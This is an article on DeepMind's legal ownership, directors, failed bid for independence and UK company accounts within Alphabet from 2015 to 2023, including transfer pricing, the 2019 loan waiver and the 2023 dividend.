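# DeepMind's corporate position within Alphabet, 2015 to 2023

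## Who owned and controlled DeepMind after 2015

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, founded in 2010 by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in January 2014; press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. In 2015 Google set up a new parent company, Alphabet, to own both Google itself and younger businesses, such as self-driving cars, that had little to do with search or advertising. DeepMind stayed in the group. In April 2023 Google merged it with Brain, the group's other large AI team (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). The combined unit took the name Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the laboratory throughout and remained chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

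People often call the DeepMind of the Alphabet years Google's "sister company". Whether that is accurate depends partly on what "DeepMind" refers to, because the name covers things with different boundaries.

DeepMind Technologies Limited, the UK company, is a legal entity that can sign contracts, owe money and be owned through shares. The laboratory is the organisation of people who work under Hassabis, whichever company employs them (other Alphabet companies employ the UK company's whole workforce). A segment is a category in Alphabet's reports to investors that groups the revenue and costs of certain businesses. Alphabet can redraw a segment without changing who owns any company, and it can merge two research teams without changing the legal companies behind them, as it did in 2023. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers that year, describes the merger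 as an "internal alignment of priorities" and states that it had no impact on the company's operations.

### Company accounts and group accounts

Most of what the public knows about DeepMind's finances comes from Companies House, the UK's register of companies. Every British limited company must file accounts there, and anyone can read them. The accounts arrive months after the year they cover. For example, Companies House received the UK company's accounts for 2022 in October 2023.

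These accounts cover one company and treat the rest of Alphabet as if it were outside customers and suppliers. They may not cover the whole laboratory, since the UK company had no branches abroad in 2022 or 2023 and the laboratory has research centres in North America and continental Europe.

Consolidated accounts, by contrast, treat a parent and all the companies it controls as a single business. The group's accountants add together the books of every company in the group and remove whatever those companies have paid one another. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2015, the annual report it files with the American securities regulator, contained two sets of consolidated accounts, one for Alphabet and one for Google.

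An example with invented numbers shows why they must. Suppose the UK company spends £100 million on research, all paid to people and firms outside the group, and then bills another Alphabet company £110 million for the work. The UK company's own accounts show turnover (the British term for revenue) of £110 million and a profit of £10 million, while the other company's accounts show a cost of £110 million. But no customer has paid Alphabet anything, because the £110 million has only moved between its companies. If a group could count such payments as revenue, it could inflate its revenue without limit by having its subsidiaries bill each other. The group accounts therefore remove the £110 million from both revenue and costs, along with the £10 million profit, and keep the £100 million paid to outsiders as a cost.

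DeepMind's UK company had a turnover of £1,527 million in 2023, all of it payment from other group companies for research and development. None of that counts as revenue in Alphabet's consolidated accounts. The profit or loss the UK company reports at Companies House therefore does not show whether Alphabet made money from DeepMind or how much DeepMind cost it.

### The chain of ownership

In the UK company's accounts for 2015, the directors named Google Ireland Holdings, a holding company in Google's Irish structure, as the direct owner. They named Alphabet, which was created that year, as the ultimate parent, meaning the company at the top of the ownership chain.

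British companies must name whoever controls them in a register of "persons with significant control". Companies House lists Alphabet as the UK company's controller from 6 April 2016, with at least 75 per cent of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. That date is when companies first had to keep the register and does not mark a purchase or transfer.

On 4 November 2019, an entry for DeepMind Holdings Limited replaced Alphabet's. DeepMind Holdings, a British company whose first officers started on 30 August that year, acquired the same powers over votes and directors. The change came days after a set of share transactions in October.

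Alphabet still owned DeepMind after another company replaced it in the register. A company normally enters the nearest owner above it that is either a British company or one with shares on a recognised stock exchange, rather than its ultimate owner. Google Ireland Holdings was neither, which probably explains why DeepMind first entered Alphabet, whose shares trade on Nasdaq. Once a British company directly owned DeepMind Technologies Limited, DeepMind entered that company instead.

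DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, describes the company as a wholly owned subsidiary of DeepMind Holdings Limited and names Alphabet as its "ultimate controlling party". The directors repeated both statements a year later. By then the company had only one share, an ordinary share with a face value of a hundredth of a penny, which carried the only vote. comptrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, a third-party web page and a weaker source than the filings, gives DeepMind Holdings 100 per cent of the shares and still lists Google Ireland Holdings as a shareholder with none.

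Google sat between DeepMind Holdings and Alphabet in the chain of ownership. In both years the directors called Google LLC, the main Google operating company, the "intermediate parent undertaking" of the UK company, meaning a company partway up that chain. Google LLC had promised in writing to support the UK company financially for at least twelve months, and the directors gave that promise as their reason for treating the UK company as able to pay its debts.

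Sister companies share a parent, and neither owns the other. Google LLC was above DeepMind Holdings, which was above DeepMind Technologies Limited, so the UK company was at least two levels below Google rather than its sister. The two were not sister companies in 2015 either, when the UK company's direct owner was a Google holding company. For the years in between, the register names only the controller that the rules require, so it does not show whether Google was in the ownership chain throughout.

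Calling DeepMind a "sister" of Google was a fair description of Alphabet's reporting segments but a wrong one of DeepMind's share ownership. Until 2023 Alphabet reported DeepMind's costs under Other Bets, the segment for its businesses outside Google, so its results listed the two separately.

### The directors on paper and the people in charge

A British company must have directors, who approve its accounts and are legally responsible for how it is run. According to Companies House, DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, all resigned as directors on 24 January 2014, almost as soon as Google bought the company. The three other directors from the start-up years also resigned that day: the venture capitalist Luke Nosek, the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, and Bart Swanson, an executive who had joined the board the previous June. Three new directors took office the same day.

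| Director | In office | Occupation given | Address given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Yi | from 24 January 2014 | attorney | Google's headquarters, Mountain View |
| Daniel Brunton | 24 January 2014 to 7 June 2016 | solicitor | 5 New Street Square, London |
| Graham Law | 24 January 2014 to 16 November 2015 | corporate director | Gordon House, Dublin |
| Paul Manicle | 16 November 2015 only | regional controller | Gordon House, Dublin |
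| Ronan Harris | 16 November 2015 to 25 October 2022 | company director | Gordon House, Dublin |
| Valentine Bohan | from 29 December 2022 | business executive | Gordon House, Dublin |

Gordon House is a Google office. The London address is the UK company's registered office, which it shares with its company secretary, an arm of the law firm Taylor Wessing. International Business Times' *Google Ireland pays just €46.5m in corporation tax even as revenues increase* identifies Harris as the head of Google's Irish operations; he was not an AI researcher. He and Yi were the only directors from June 2016 until Harris left in October 2022, and Yi was the sole director for the next two months. Other group companies covered the directors' pay, at least in 2021 and 2022.

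People from the same group ran the new holding company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. Companies House lists two directors, Yi and Manicle, both appointed on 30 August 2019. Yi is listed this time with a Google address in New York. Manicle had served on the board of DeepMind Technologies Limited for a single day four years earlier.

Hassabis ran the laboratory, although the UK company's directors included a lawyer in California and a manager in Dublin. Large groups commonly fill the boards of their subsidiaries with in-house lawyers and finance staff, who sign the accounts and keep the company within the law. In DeepMind's accounts for 2022, the directors said that they delegated day-to-day decisions to management. They also said that management supplied information on research collaborations, business relationships and compliance first to "the Alphabet board", and that this information was then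 shared with the UK company's own directors.

The accounts for 2022 and 2023 do not name the executive Hassabis reported to. Whether he reported to Google or Alphabet makes little practical difference after December 2019, when Sundar Pichai, already chief executive of Google, also became chief executive of Alphabet. Before then Larry Page ran Alphabet, and the filings do not show whether he or Pichai oversaw DeepMind.

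The filings show that the founders had little formal power. They had no seat on the board and no shares in the company, and its owner had the right to appoint and dismiss directors. By most accounts the laboratory had a good deal of freedom, but any freedom it had depended on Google's consent or on private agreements that do not appear at Companies House.

### The attempts to win independence

The founders knew this and spent years trying to change it. Information about the talks comes mostly from journalists, who relied mostly on anonymous sources. The evidence for the ownership chain, by contrast, is in documents that directors signed and, for the company accounts, auditors checked.

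Hal Hodson reported in 2019 in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" as part of Google's purchase of the company. Under the agreement, an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that DeepMind built. If Hodson's unnamed source was right, the founders had sold the company but kept a claim on the most important product it might build. That claim would be contractual, so it would not appear in a register of shareholders.

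The founders then sought a firmer arrangement. According to press accounts based on unnamed current and former employees, DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 that the laboratory would separate from Google and become a "global interest company". The name expressed the idea that a technology with consequences for the whole world should not belong to one corporation. British law has no such category of company, so lawyers still had to find a suitable legal structure.

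They turned to the company limited by guarantee, a form many British charities use. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members, who promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails and usually take no profit from it. Under the reported terms, Alphabet would have kept funding the research and received an exclusive licence to use the results, provided it kept them out of weapons and surveillance.

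This request was radical because Alphabet controlled DeepMind Technologies Limited through a chain of share ownership, and a company limited by guarantee has no shares. Alphabet would have kept paying DeepMind's bills and using its technology, but would have lost the power to choose its directors. That alone could explain why Google hesitated, though Google has not published any document giving its reasons.

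Former employees also told reporters that DeepMind had registered its new holding company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, in 2019 to prepare for a separation. The dates are consistent with this, but the filings neither confirm nor refute it, because a company does not have to tell Companies House why it exists. The holding company's only directors were Yi and Manicle, both at Google addresses, and later accounts place it below Google LLC. It was never used for a separation, even if someone had intended it for that purpose.

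The talks ended in the spring of 2021. Parmy Olson broke the news in The Wall Street Journal that May, and other outlets retold it, including techyes in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Singh (2021) wrote in another summary, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, that Alphabet had called off the negotiations in late April. DeepMind's managers had proposed options including a partial spin-out, which would have made the laboratory a separate company in which Alphabet kept a stake, and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, but they got neither. Singh added that an ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but that Google executives would hold most of its seats. This was close to a reversal of the board in Hodson's account, which was supposed to keep the most powerful technology out of Google's sole control.

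DeepMind did not deny that there had been talks. It said publicly that it had explored various structures within Alphabet over the years to find the best way to support its research, and that it still had both operational autonomy and Alphabet's backing. This is milder than the anonymous account, and the phrase "within Alphabet" leaves out any idea of leaving the group. Both accounts can be partly true. A company limited by guarantee that depended on Alphabet's money and licensed its work only to Alphabet might look like a departure to the people inside it and like an internal rearrangement to a spokesperson.

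The sources agree on the outcome. Between the start of 2020 and October 2023, Companies House recorded two changes of director at DeepMind Technologies Limited and the usual yearly accounts and confirmation statements, but no new controller or change of legal form.

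## How the UK company was paid, and why its losses became profits

DeepMind Technologies Limited earned its income from other Alphabet companies, and most of its costs were charges from them. Its profit or loss therefore depended largely on what the group's companies charged one another. They paid the UK company much less than it spent until 2019, and slightly more than it spent from 2020.

### The money in 2023

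Other Alphabet companies employed and paid the UK company's staff, then billed it for the cost through internal charges called recharges. The directors listed this dependence as a business risk because the company's research would suffer if the rest of the group failed to hire and keep good people. In DeepMind's 2023 accounts, the recharges total £826.2 million and make up the entire "staff costs and other related costs" item.

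Another £564.5 million of costs brought the total to £1,390.6 million. All of this appears under "administration expenses", a standard heading that here includes research.

The UK company then billed other group companies for its research and development. According to DeepMind's 2022 accounts, it charged its expenses for the work plus a margin, which tax specialists call "cost plus" pricing. In 2023 the fees came to £1,526.9 million, £136.2 million more than the expenses. That surplus is the operating profit. It equalled 9.8 per cent of expenses, compared with 7.0 per cent in 2022 and 8.9 per cent in 2021.

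DeepMind does not publish the rate in its contracts, and these averages may combine more than one rate. For example, the group could pay a margin on researchers' time but none on bills that the UK company passes on.

In 2023 the company earned £12.2 million in interest, nearly all of it from loans to other group companies. Its profit after £35.5 million in tax was £112.9 million.

The group paid the UK company a margin above its costs mostly for tax reasons. Under transfer-pricing rules, companies in the same group must charge each other roughly what unrelated businesses would. An independent research contractor would not work at cost for long, so the tax authorities expect a company like this one to make a profit, which Britain can then tax. The UK company could set losses from earlier years against some of its later profits, which reduced its immediate tax bill.

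The UK company did not necessarily receive the £1.5 billion in cash. Alphabet pools cash from its subsidiaries, and much of what they owe one another stays on their books as unpaid balances. At the end of 2023, other group companies owed the UK company £332.1 million, and it owed them £122.2 million.

### The results from 2015 to 2023

The last column of the table shows turnover as a percentage of administration expenses. A figure below 100 per cent means the fees did not cover the company's running costs. Amounts are in millions of pounds.

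| Year | Turnover | Administration expenses | Staff and related costs | Profit or loss after tax | Turnover as share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | – | 44.2 | – | – |
| 2016 | 40.3 | 164 | 104.7 | −126.6 (before tax) | 25% |
| 2017 | 54.4 | 333.8 | 200 | −302.2 | 16% |
| 2018 | 102.8 | 568 | 398 | −470.2 | 18% |
| 2019 | 265.5 | 717 | 468 | −476.6 | 37% |
| 2020 | 826.2 | 780 | 473 | 43.8 | 106% |
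| 2021 | 1,364.7 | 1,253.5 | 969.4 | 102.4 | 109% |
| 2022 | 1,080.7 | 1,009.6 | 594.5 | 60.9 | 107% |
| 2023 | 1,526.9 | 1,390.6 | 826.2 | 112.9 | 110% |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from the company's accounts. Those for earlier years come from journalists who read the accounts as they appeared and did not always report the same line item. For 2016, Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) gives a loss of £123.5 million, roughly turnover minus expenses. Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* (2018) gives £126.6 million for the same year, a loss before tax that probably includes interest. For 2017, Business Insider gives a pre-tax loss of £281.9 million, while Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) gives £302.2 million. Tax probably explains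 the difference between the 2017 figures.

The table puts staff costs of £473 million in 2020, although ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* dates them to 2019. This is because The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020), published before the 2020 accounts existed, gives £468 million for 2019, and Analytics India Magazine treats £473 million as the following year's figure.

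DeepMind filed its 2021 accounts twice. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists the original on 27 September 2022 and an amended set on 13 October, with no description of what changed, so it is unclear whether the amendment altered any figures or only some wording. The 2021 figures in the table are the comparative figures in DeepMind's 2022 accounts, which the directors signed almost a year after the amendment, so they should include any correction.

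Staff costs rose more than tenfold between 2015 and 2019, but they are a poor guide to how many people the laboratory employed. According to Quartz, they covered travel, office hardware and software as well as pay. They also vary with the shares that Alphabet gives its employees. Staff costs fell by 39 per cent in 2022. The directors attributed that year's fall in administration expenses to lower staff costs, "including stock based compensation and other related charges", and did not mention job cuts.

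The 2017 accounts that Business Insider read did not include staff numbers, but Hassabis had said that year that DeepMind had about 700 employees. Dividing £200 million by 700 gives about £286,000 per employee, but this is not an average salary, because the £200 million covers more than pay and the 700 people may not all have worked for the UK company.

### What changed in 2020

Between 2019 and 2020 the UK company's turnover rose by £561 million and its expenses by £63 million, so almost all of the move from loss to profit came from higher fees. If fees had covered 37 per cent of expenses in 2020, as they did in 2019, turnover would have been about £289 million and the company would have lost about £491 million before interest and tax.

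In the earlier years the fees seem to have paid for particular jobs. A DeepMind spokeswoman told Business Insider in 2018 that turnover mostly reflected work for Google, such as using AI to cool its data centres and improving Google Assistant. DeepMind's health projects earned nothing. By this account, Google paid for the applied work, but the rest of the research, which accounted for most of the company's spending, had no customer even within Alphabet. Other Alphabet money had to cover it, including a loan that another group company later waived.

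From 2020 the fees exceeded expenses every year, by between 6 and 10 per cent up to 2023, even though expenses rose and fell by hundreds of millions of pounds. The most likely explanation is that Alphabet moved the UK company to a contract under which other group companies paid for all of its research, plus a margin. DeepMind's accounts for 2024 call the income "contract research and development service revenue". In tax language, contract research is work that one company does at another's expense and risk, and the payer usually owns the results. Such a contract would also fit the company's transfer of intellectual property within the group in 2019, because a company that no longer owned the results of its research would have little reason to keep paying for it.

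The change may have begun before 2020. Turnover rose by 158 per cent in 2019, and Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) attributes the rise largely to the company's work as a research arm for its owner. A new contract that started late in 2019, with only part of the year on the new terms, could explain the rise. More ordinary work for Google could also explain it, and the totals don't show which explanation is right.

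The directors do not mention a change of contract in the accounts for 2022, 2023 or 2024, and ITPro reported that DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump in revenue in 2020. The explanation that the contract changed is therefore an inference from the numbers and the later revenue policy, though a fairly strong one.

The company's income was an internal price, and Alphabet had some freedom in setting it. At the time, ITPro mentioned a suggestion of "creative accounting", and an anonymous industry insider said that the sums Alphabet paid for internal services could be "entirely arbitrary". That overstates Alphabet's freedom. The auditors, Ernst & Young, treated the recharges as a place where managers might manipulate the accounts, and they reviewed the company's transfer-pricing policy and tested the calculations behind the recharges. They gave the accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 a clean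 opinion. Tax authorities can also challenge a price that no independent company would accept.

### Why the profit does not show outside sales

Several headlines in 2021 announced that DeepMind had become profitable. A cost-plus contract produces a profit whether or not anyone uses the research, so the profit is not evidence that DeepMind had started to sell something, as most readers would assume, or that it had become more closely tied to Google's business. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) connected the profit with closer ties to Google, and those ties may well have grown closer.

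This arrangement also makes turnover follow costs, which is not usually the case with sales to outsiders. In 2022 the UK company's expenses fell by £244 million and its turnover by £284 million, each a drop of about a fifth. In 2023 expenses rose by £381 million and turnover by £446 million. As long as the margin stays the same, a company paid this way earns more profit by spending more.

According to DeepMind, its turnover in 2024 again consisted of payments from other group companies. Turnover fell to £1,325.4 million and expenses to £1,114.3 million, leaving a surplus of £211 million. This was 18.9 per cent of expenses, about twice the 2023 margin, at which the surplus would have been about £109 million. Profit after tax still rose, from £113 million to £174 million. The directors give no reason for the wider margin.

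### The argument over the losses

Before 2020, the debate was instead about what DeepMind's losses meant for AI. The best-known contribution came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, who wrote about the 2018 results in *Wired* in August 2019. He pointed out that research costs money and that physicists had spent far more on the Large Hadron Collider, so he did not take the losses as proof of failure. His concern was that DeepMind had invested heavily in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. He thought the method was too narrow and brittle to justify that investment. He also feared that disappointment with DeepMind could damage confidence in AI more widely.

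The Next Web (2021) described DeepMind as a research laboratory that had become a "semi-commercial outfit" to survive, and warned that its owner might not pay for ever. TechTalks explained that the commercial side was hard because of how reinforcement learning works. A developer can put an image classifier or a speech recogniser straight into a new product, but often has to train a reinforcement-learning system in the setting where it will be used, which many organisations cannot afford.

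The arguments against this worry were based on Alphabet's size and the laboratory's purpose. Quartz had already called DeepMind's losses "a small drop in a large ocean" in 2017, since Alphabet had earned $19 billion the year before. In a statement about the 2017 results, Hassabis said that DeepMind was on "a long-term scientific mission" and intended to keep investing in it. On that view, a yearly loss is the cost of the research, and DeepMind should be judged on its science.

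The science has since done better than the critics feared. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold learned mainly from known protein structures rather than by trial and error, so its success does not quite refute Marcus.

The loss was only the part of DeepMind's costs that other group companies had not covered through fees, so it was the wrong measure of what Alphabet was risking. When those companies began to pay for everything, the loss disappeared, although the UK company was spending more than before. Anyone who thought £568 million of expenses in 2018 was too much to bet on one approach had more reason to worry in 2023, when the company reported a profit and expenses of £1,391 million. The change from loss to profit in 2020 also gave those who thought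 the research was worth the money no reason to change their minds.

### What the UK accounts leave out

The accounts do not identify which Alphabet companies paid the fees, so readers cannot tell whether the money came from Google's advertising business, its cloud business or a company that holds intellectual property. Directors must normally break turnover down by type of business and by market, but the regulations let them withhold the breakdown if disclosing it would seriously harm the company's interests. DeepMind's directors cite those regulations. A separate exemption covers dealings between wholly owned members of the same group.

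They also give little detail about the £564.5 million of non-staff costs in 2023. Academic donations and sponsorships accounted for £14.4 million, and depreciation and the audit fee together for about £0.1 million. The remaining £550 million or so is unexplained, but was probably for computing. The UK company's equipment and furniture had a book value of only £284,000 at the end of 2023, so it did not own the machines on which the laboratory trained its models. Quartz reported that in 2016 the company paid a "management service fee" of £41.1 million for property and for running its computer systems. Analytics India Magazine reported that DeepMind rented Google's specialised AI chips at a discount, but that outsiders did not know how much Google charged.

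According to the 2024 accounts, DeepMind's non-staff costs fell from £564 million to £102 million that year, while staff costs rose by £186 million. The directors attributed the overall fall in expenses to lower recharges from group companies. Since recharges for staff had risen, other recharges must have fallen sharply. Much of the £564 million was therefore probably internal charges too.

Another Alphabet company probably bore a computing cost in 2024 that it had previously passed on to the UK company. The laboratory is unlikely to have needed so much less computing that year, when it was building Google's main AI models. If so, the UK company's expenses fell without the laboratory's work becoming cheaper.

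The same problem affects every year in the table. When another Alphabet company pays for DeepMind's researchers or computers and does not bill the UK company, the cost does not appear in the accounts filed at Companies House. These accounts may also exclude most of the work of the former Brain team, which merged with DeepMind in 2023. If Google saved electricity or improved a product because of DeepMind's research, the benefit appeared in Google's results, and the UK company recorded only the fee.

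## How Alphabet funded the losses and reorganised the company in 2019

Until 2020 the UK company's fees fell far short of its expenses, and loans from other Alphabet companies covered most of the difference. At the end of 2018 it had total assets of £118 million and about £1.04 billion of debts due within a year, a balance-sheet shortfall of roughly £922 million. BNN Bloomberg reported that £883 million of the debt was a loan from the company's owner.

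### Why the company could keep trading

A British company does not have to close just because its debts exceed its assets. Usually a creditor must first ask a court to wind it up, and DeepMind's largest creditor was also its owner. DeepMind's directors still needed grounds for preparing the accounts on a "going concern" basis, which assumes that the company will stay in business. Directors who let a company run up debts with no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvency can also become personally liable.

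They relied on a letter of support, in which a richer company in the group promises to keep funding a poorer one. BNN Bloomberg reported that DeepMind had written assurances of support for at least another year when it published its 2018 results. Google LLC's promises for the 2022 and 2023 accounts covered DeepMind's debts to all its creditors. Each promise ran from the day the directors approved the accounts, so Google had to renew it every year.

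A letter of support reassures the directors and the auditors, but it is weaker than a guarantee because it does not normally let an unpaid supplier sue the company that wrote it. Google LLC kept promising support after the UK company became profitable. At the end of 2023 DeepMind had net assets of £382 million, but other group companies owed it £332 million, so its ability to pay its bills still depended on them.

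DeepMind owed £883 million to its parent, Alphabet, which had no reason to demand repayment and force a sale of the laboratory, as a bank could have done. Headlines about DeepMind's "billion-dollar debt" were therefore misleading in suggesting that it was in financial trouble. The loan cancelled out in Alphabet's consolidated accounts, but the money was still a real cost to Alphabet because DeepMind had already spent it on research.

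### The waiver of £1.1 billion

In 2019 Google Ireland Holdings Unlimited Company, which then owned the UK company directly, waived repayment of its loans to DeepMind. Thomson (2020), in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, put the amount at £1.1 billion and reported that DeepMind's parent had also agreed to continue its funding. According to CFO, a trade publication for finance executives, the waiver covered the loans and all the interest on them. That interest and new borrowing during 2019 probably explain why the amount was larger than the £883 million of a year earlier.

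The waived debt is almost certainly the "capital contribution" of £1,114.8 million in DeepMind's later accounts, because the amounts are so close. The contribution was part of the company's equity at the start of 2021 and was unchanged at the end of 2023. The directors define a capital contribution as equity from the company's owners that is "irrevocable, non-refundable and unconditional in all respects".

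DeepMind still reported a loss of £477 million for 2019 because the debt its owner waived did not count as income. A borrower normally records a gain when an outside lender forgives a debt, but when an owner does so in its role as owner, the borrower treats the forgiven debt as an investment and adds it directly to equity. Had DeepMind counted the waiver as income, it would have reported a profit of about £638 million in a year when its fees covered little more than a third of its expenses.

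Nobody outside the group could have forced Alphabet to waive DeepMind's debt, although City AM's *Google owned AI firm DeepMind turns profit for first time* described it as "forced to write off" the debt. CFO more accurately described the waiver as part of a heavy subsidy, but the subsidy had begun years earlier, when the group lent money that DeepMind had little prospect of repaying from its own income. The waiver improved the position of outside creditors, because a loan from the owner could have competed with their claims in a liquidation, whereas equity comes last.

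### The transactions of October 2019

The group then changed the UK company's share capital and moved some of its property, all within eight days.

On 24 October the company issued new shares, 5.25 billion of them at 10 pence each (£525 million) according to comptrack. That figure needs checking, because the same web page mixes real data with placeholders, showing DeepMind's 2024 turnover as £1,325.4 million in one place and £142.3 million in another. It can be tested against the company's net assets, which were £281.0 million at the start of 2021. Subtracting the 2020 profit of £43.8 million gives net assets of about £237 million at the end of 2019.

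| Change in net assets during 2019 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Position at the end of 2018 | −922 |
| Debt waived by the owner | +1,115 |
| Loss for the year | −477 |
| Position without new shares | −284 |
| Share issue, according to comptrack | +525 |
| Expected position at the end of 2019 | 241 |
| Position derived from later accounts | 237 |

The two results differ by £4 million, which rounding in the 2018 debt figure could explain, so an issue of about £525 million looks right. Together with the waiver, it brought the owner's contribution to about £1.64 billion, roughly four times the £400 million that Google paid for DeepMind in 2014, according to City AM.

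On 28 October the UK company carried out a capital reduction, which removed a restriction on the money shareholders had paid for new shares. A company ordinarily cannot return that money to shareholders, because it becomes part of the capital that creditors rely on for protection. Companies House received the shareholders' resolutions, a solvency statement, a new statement of capital and a further statement by the directors that day.

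Under the Companies Act 2006, a private company can reduce its capital without going to court if its shareholders pass a special resolution and every director signs a solvency statement. Each director must believe that the company can pay its debts now and as they fall due over the next year. Signing without reasonable grounds for that belief is a criminal offence. The directors, Kenneth Yi and Ronan Harris, would have found the statement much easier to sign once the owner had waived the £1.1 billion. The waiver therefore probably came before the statement, though press reports give only the year, 2019.

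When a company reduces its capital in this way, the amount cancelled normally becomes a realised profit, which the company can count towards payments to shareholders. DeepMind lost £1,249 million between 2017 and 2019, but the accumulated deficit on its profit and loss account at the end of 2019 was only about £878 million. The cancelled capital is the most likely source of the difference.

On 31 October the company distributed intellectual property with a book value of nil. A distribution is a transfer of a company's assets, in cash or in kind, to its shareholders. A company may make one only if its accumulated realised profits exceed its accumulated realised losses. When it distributes property, the amount of the distribution is generally the property's book value, so distributing an asset recorded at nil uses up none of the available profit. This rule applies only if the company has some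 available profit before the distribution.

This requirement may explain the order of events. Even with the waiver, the company would have ended 2019 with a deficit of about £284 million. The share issue raised enough to remove the deficit, the capital reduction turned the new capital into distributable profit, and the company made the distribution three days later. This explanation is an inference from the dates and amounts, and it assumes that the waiver also counted as a realised profit.

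The group may also have wanted to make the UK company easier to transfer to DeepMind Holdings, which became its registered controller on 4 November. A company with very few shares is simpler to pass to a new owner than one with billions.

Some of the changes may also have been connected with the founders' attempt to win independence. DeepMind Holdings had a sister company, DeepMind Labs Limited, whose first officers were also appointed on 30 August 2019, according to Companies House. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a third-party copy of the register, describes it as a research company limited by guarantee, the form that DeepMind's lawyers had reportedly chosen for an independent laboratory.

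Alphabet controlled DeepMind Labs from the start, and DeepMind Holdings took over control in November 2019. Yi and Paul Manicle left its board in July 2021, about two and a half months after the independence talks reportedly ended. The company entered a solvent liquidation in June 2023 and was dissolved in March 2025. Its legal form partly supports the former employees who said that the new companies were preparation for a separation, but it does not show that the October transactions served the same purpose.

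### What the company gave up

In the 2018 accounts, which reached Companies House in August 2019, the directors announced a transfer of the property to a Google company. The transfer was apparently tied to Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. In the 2019 accounts, they instead described the distribution as part of a wider reorganisation of the group.

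The timing fits the first description. DeepMind announced in November 2018 that the Streams team would join Google's new health division, and the team completed the move in September 2019, six weeks before the distribution.

9to5Google noted that the move raised fears about privacy, because DeepMind had promised never to link patients' records to Google's products or accounts. Hospitals controlled those records and DeepMind handled them on the hospitals' behalf, so DeepMind could not give them to its shareholder as it could its own software. The distribution of intellectual property therefore did not settle who could use them.

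DeepMind's transfer of property to its shareholder may also have been part of a wider reorganisation at Alphabet. Alphabet told investors that it had simplified its legal structure at the end of 2019 and now licensed intellectual property from the United States rather than Bermuda. Google Ireland Holdings, registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda, had been central to the old arrangement. It also directly owned the UK company until the start of November, so it was probably the shareholder that received DeepMind's property. Alphabet had good reason to collect rights from its subsidiaries before bringing its licensing together in the United States.

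DeepMind's probable move to contract research at around the same time also suggests that it transferred more than Streams. But DeepMind Technologies Limited still appeared as the owner on American patents granted after 2019. It may have kept legal title while another company held the right to exploit the inventions, or the distribution may have covered only part of its portfolio. The Streams transfer was most plausibly the planned first part of a larger reorganisation, but the evidence does not show how much else moved.

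The nil book value does not show whether the intellectual property was worthless or worth billions. DeepMind records research costs as an expense in the year it incurs them, and its directors say that none of its development spending meets the conditions for recording an asset. An invention made inside the company therefore has no value in its books, however useful it is. If DeepMind had bought the property, it would initially have recorded it at the purchase price. The nil value therefore suggests that DeepMind had developed the property itself or had already written off what it paid.

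Tax authorities generally look at market value when connected companies transfer property, so the nil figure would not have determined any tax due. DeepMind's 2023 accounts mention continuing discussions with tax authorities about earlier years, but the directors withhold the details. Nothing connects those discussions to the 2019 distribution.

### The dividend of 2023

In 2023 the UK company paid a dividend of £175 million to DeepMind Holdings, which held its only share.

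The dividend looks odd because the company's profit and loss account started the year £670.6 million in deficit. The year's profit of £112.9 million reduced the deficit to £557.6 million, and the dividend increased it to £732.6 million.

The legal test, however, covers all of a company's realised profits and losses, whatever heading they appear under. British accounting guidance generally treats an owner's gift as a realised profit if it is cash or the waiver of a loan made in cash. If the £1,114.8 million capital contribution qualifies, the company had about £557 million available to distribute before the dividend and about £382 million after it. The directors do not publish this calculation, but it is the most likely basis for the payment. Without the contribution, the dividend would have been unlawful, and a shareholder who knew that would have had to repay it.

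The dividend was close to the company's combined profits for 2022 and 2023, which were £173.8 million. In effect, it sent most of the margin on DeepMind's research to the companies that own it, and none went directly to Alphabet's outside shareholders. The company seems to have kept its 2024 profit, since comptrack shows its net assets rising that year by £173.9 million, which matches its profit after tax.

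## How Alphabet reported DeepMind, and what changed in 2023

Alphabet's shareholders got information about DeepMind from the group's consolidated accounts, where it was a small part of the total, and from a note that divided the group's revenue and operating result among a few segments.

### How the segments work

American accounting rules define operating segments as the parts of a business whose results top managers review separately. A company must generally publish figures for any segment with at least a tenth of the combined revenue, profit or loss, or assets of all its segments. It can report the smaller ones together.

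According to Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2018), only Google was large enough to report separately in 2018, and Alphabet combined its other businesses as Other Bets. Google made an operating profit of $36.5 billion that year, so another segment would have needed a profit or loss of about $3.7 billion to pass the earnings test. Other Bets together lost $3.4 billion on revenue of $595 million. Alphabet later split Google into two segments, Google Services (mainly search, advertising, YouTube and devices) and Google Cloud, but kept Other Bets as one.

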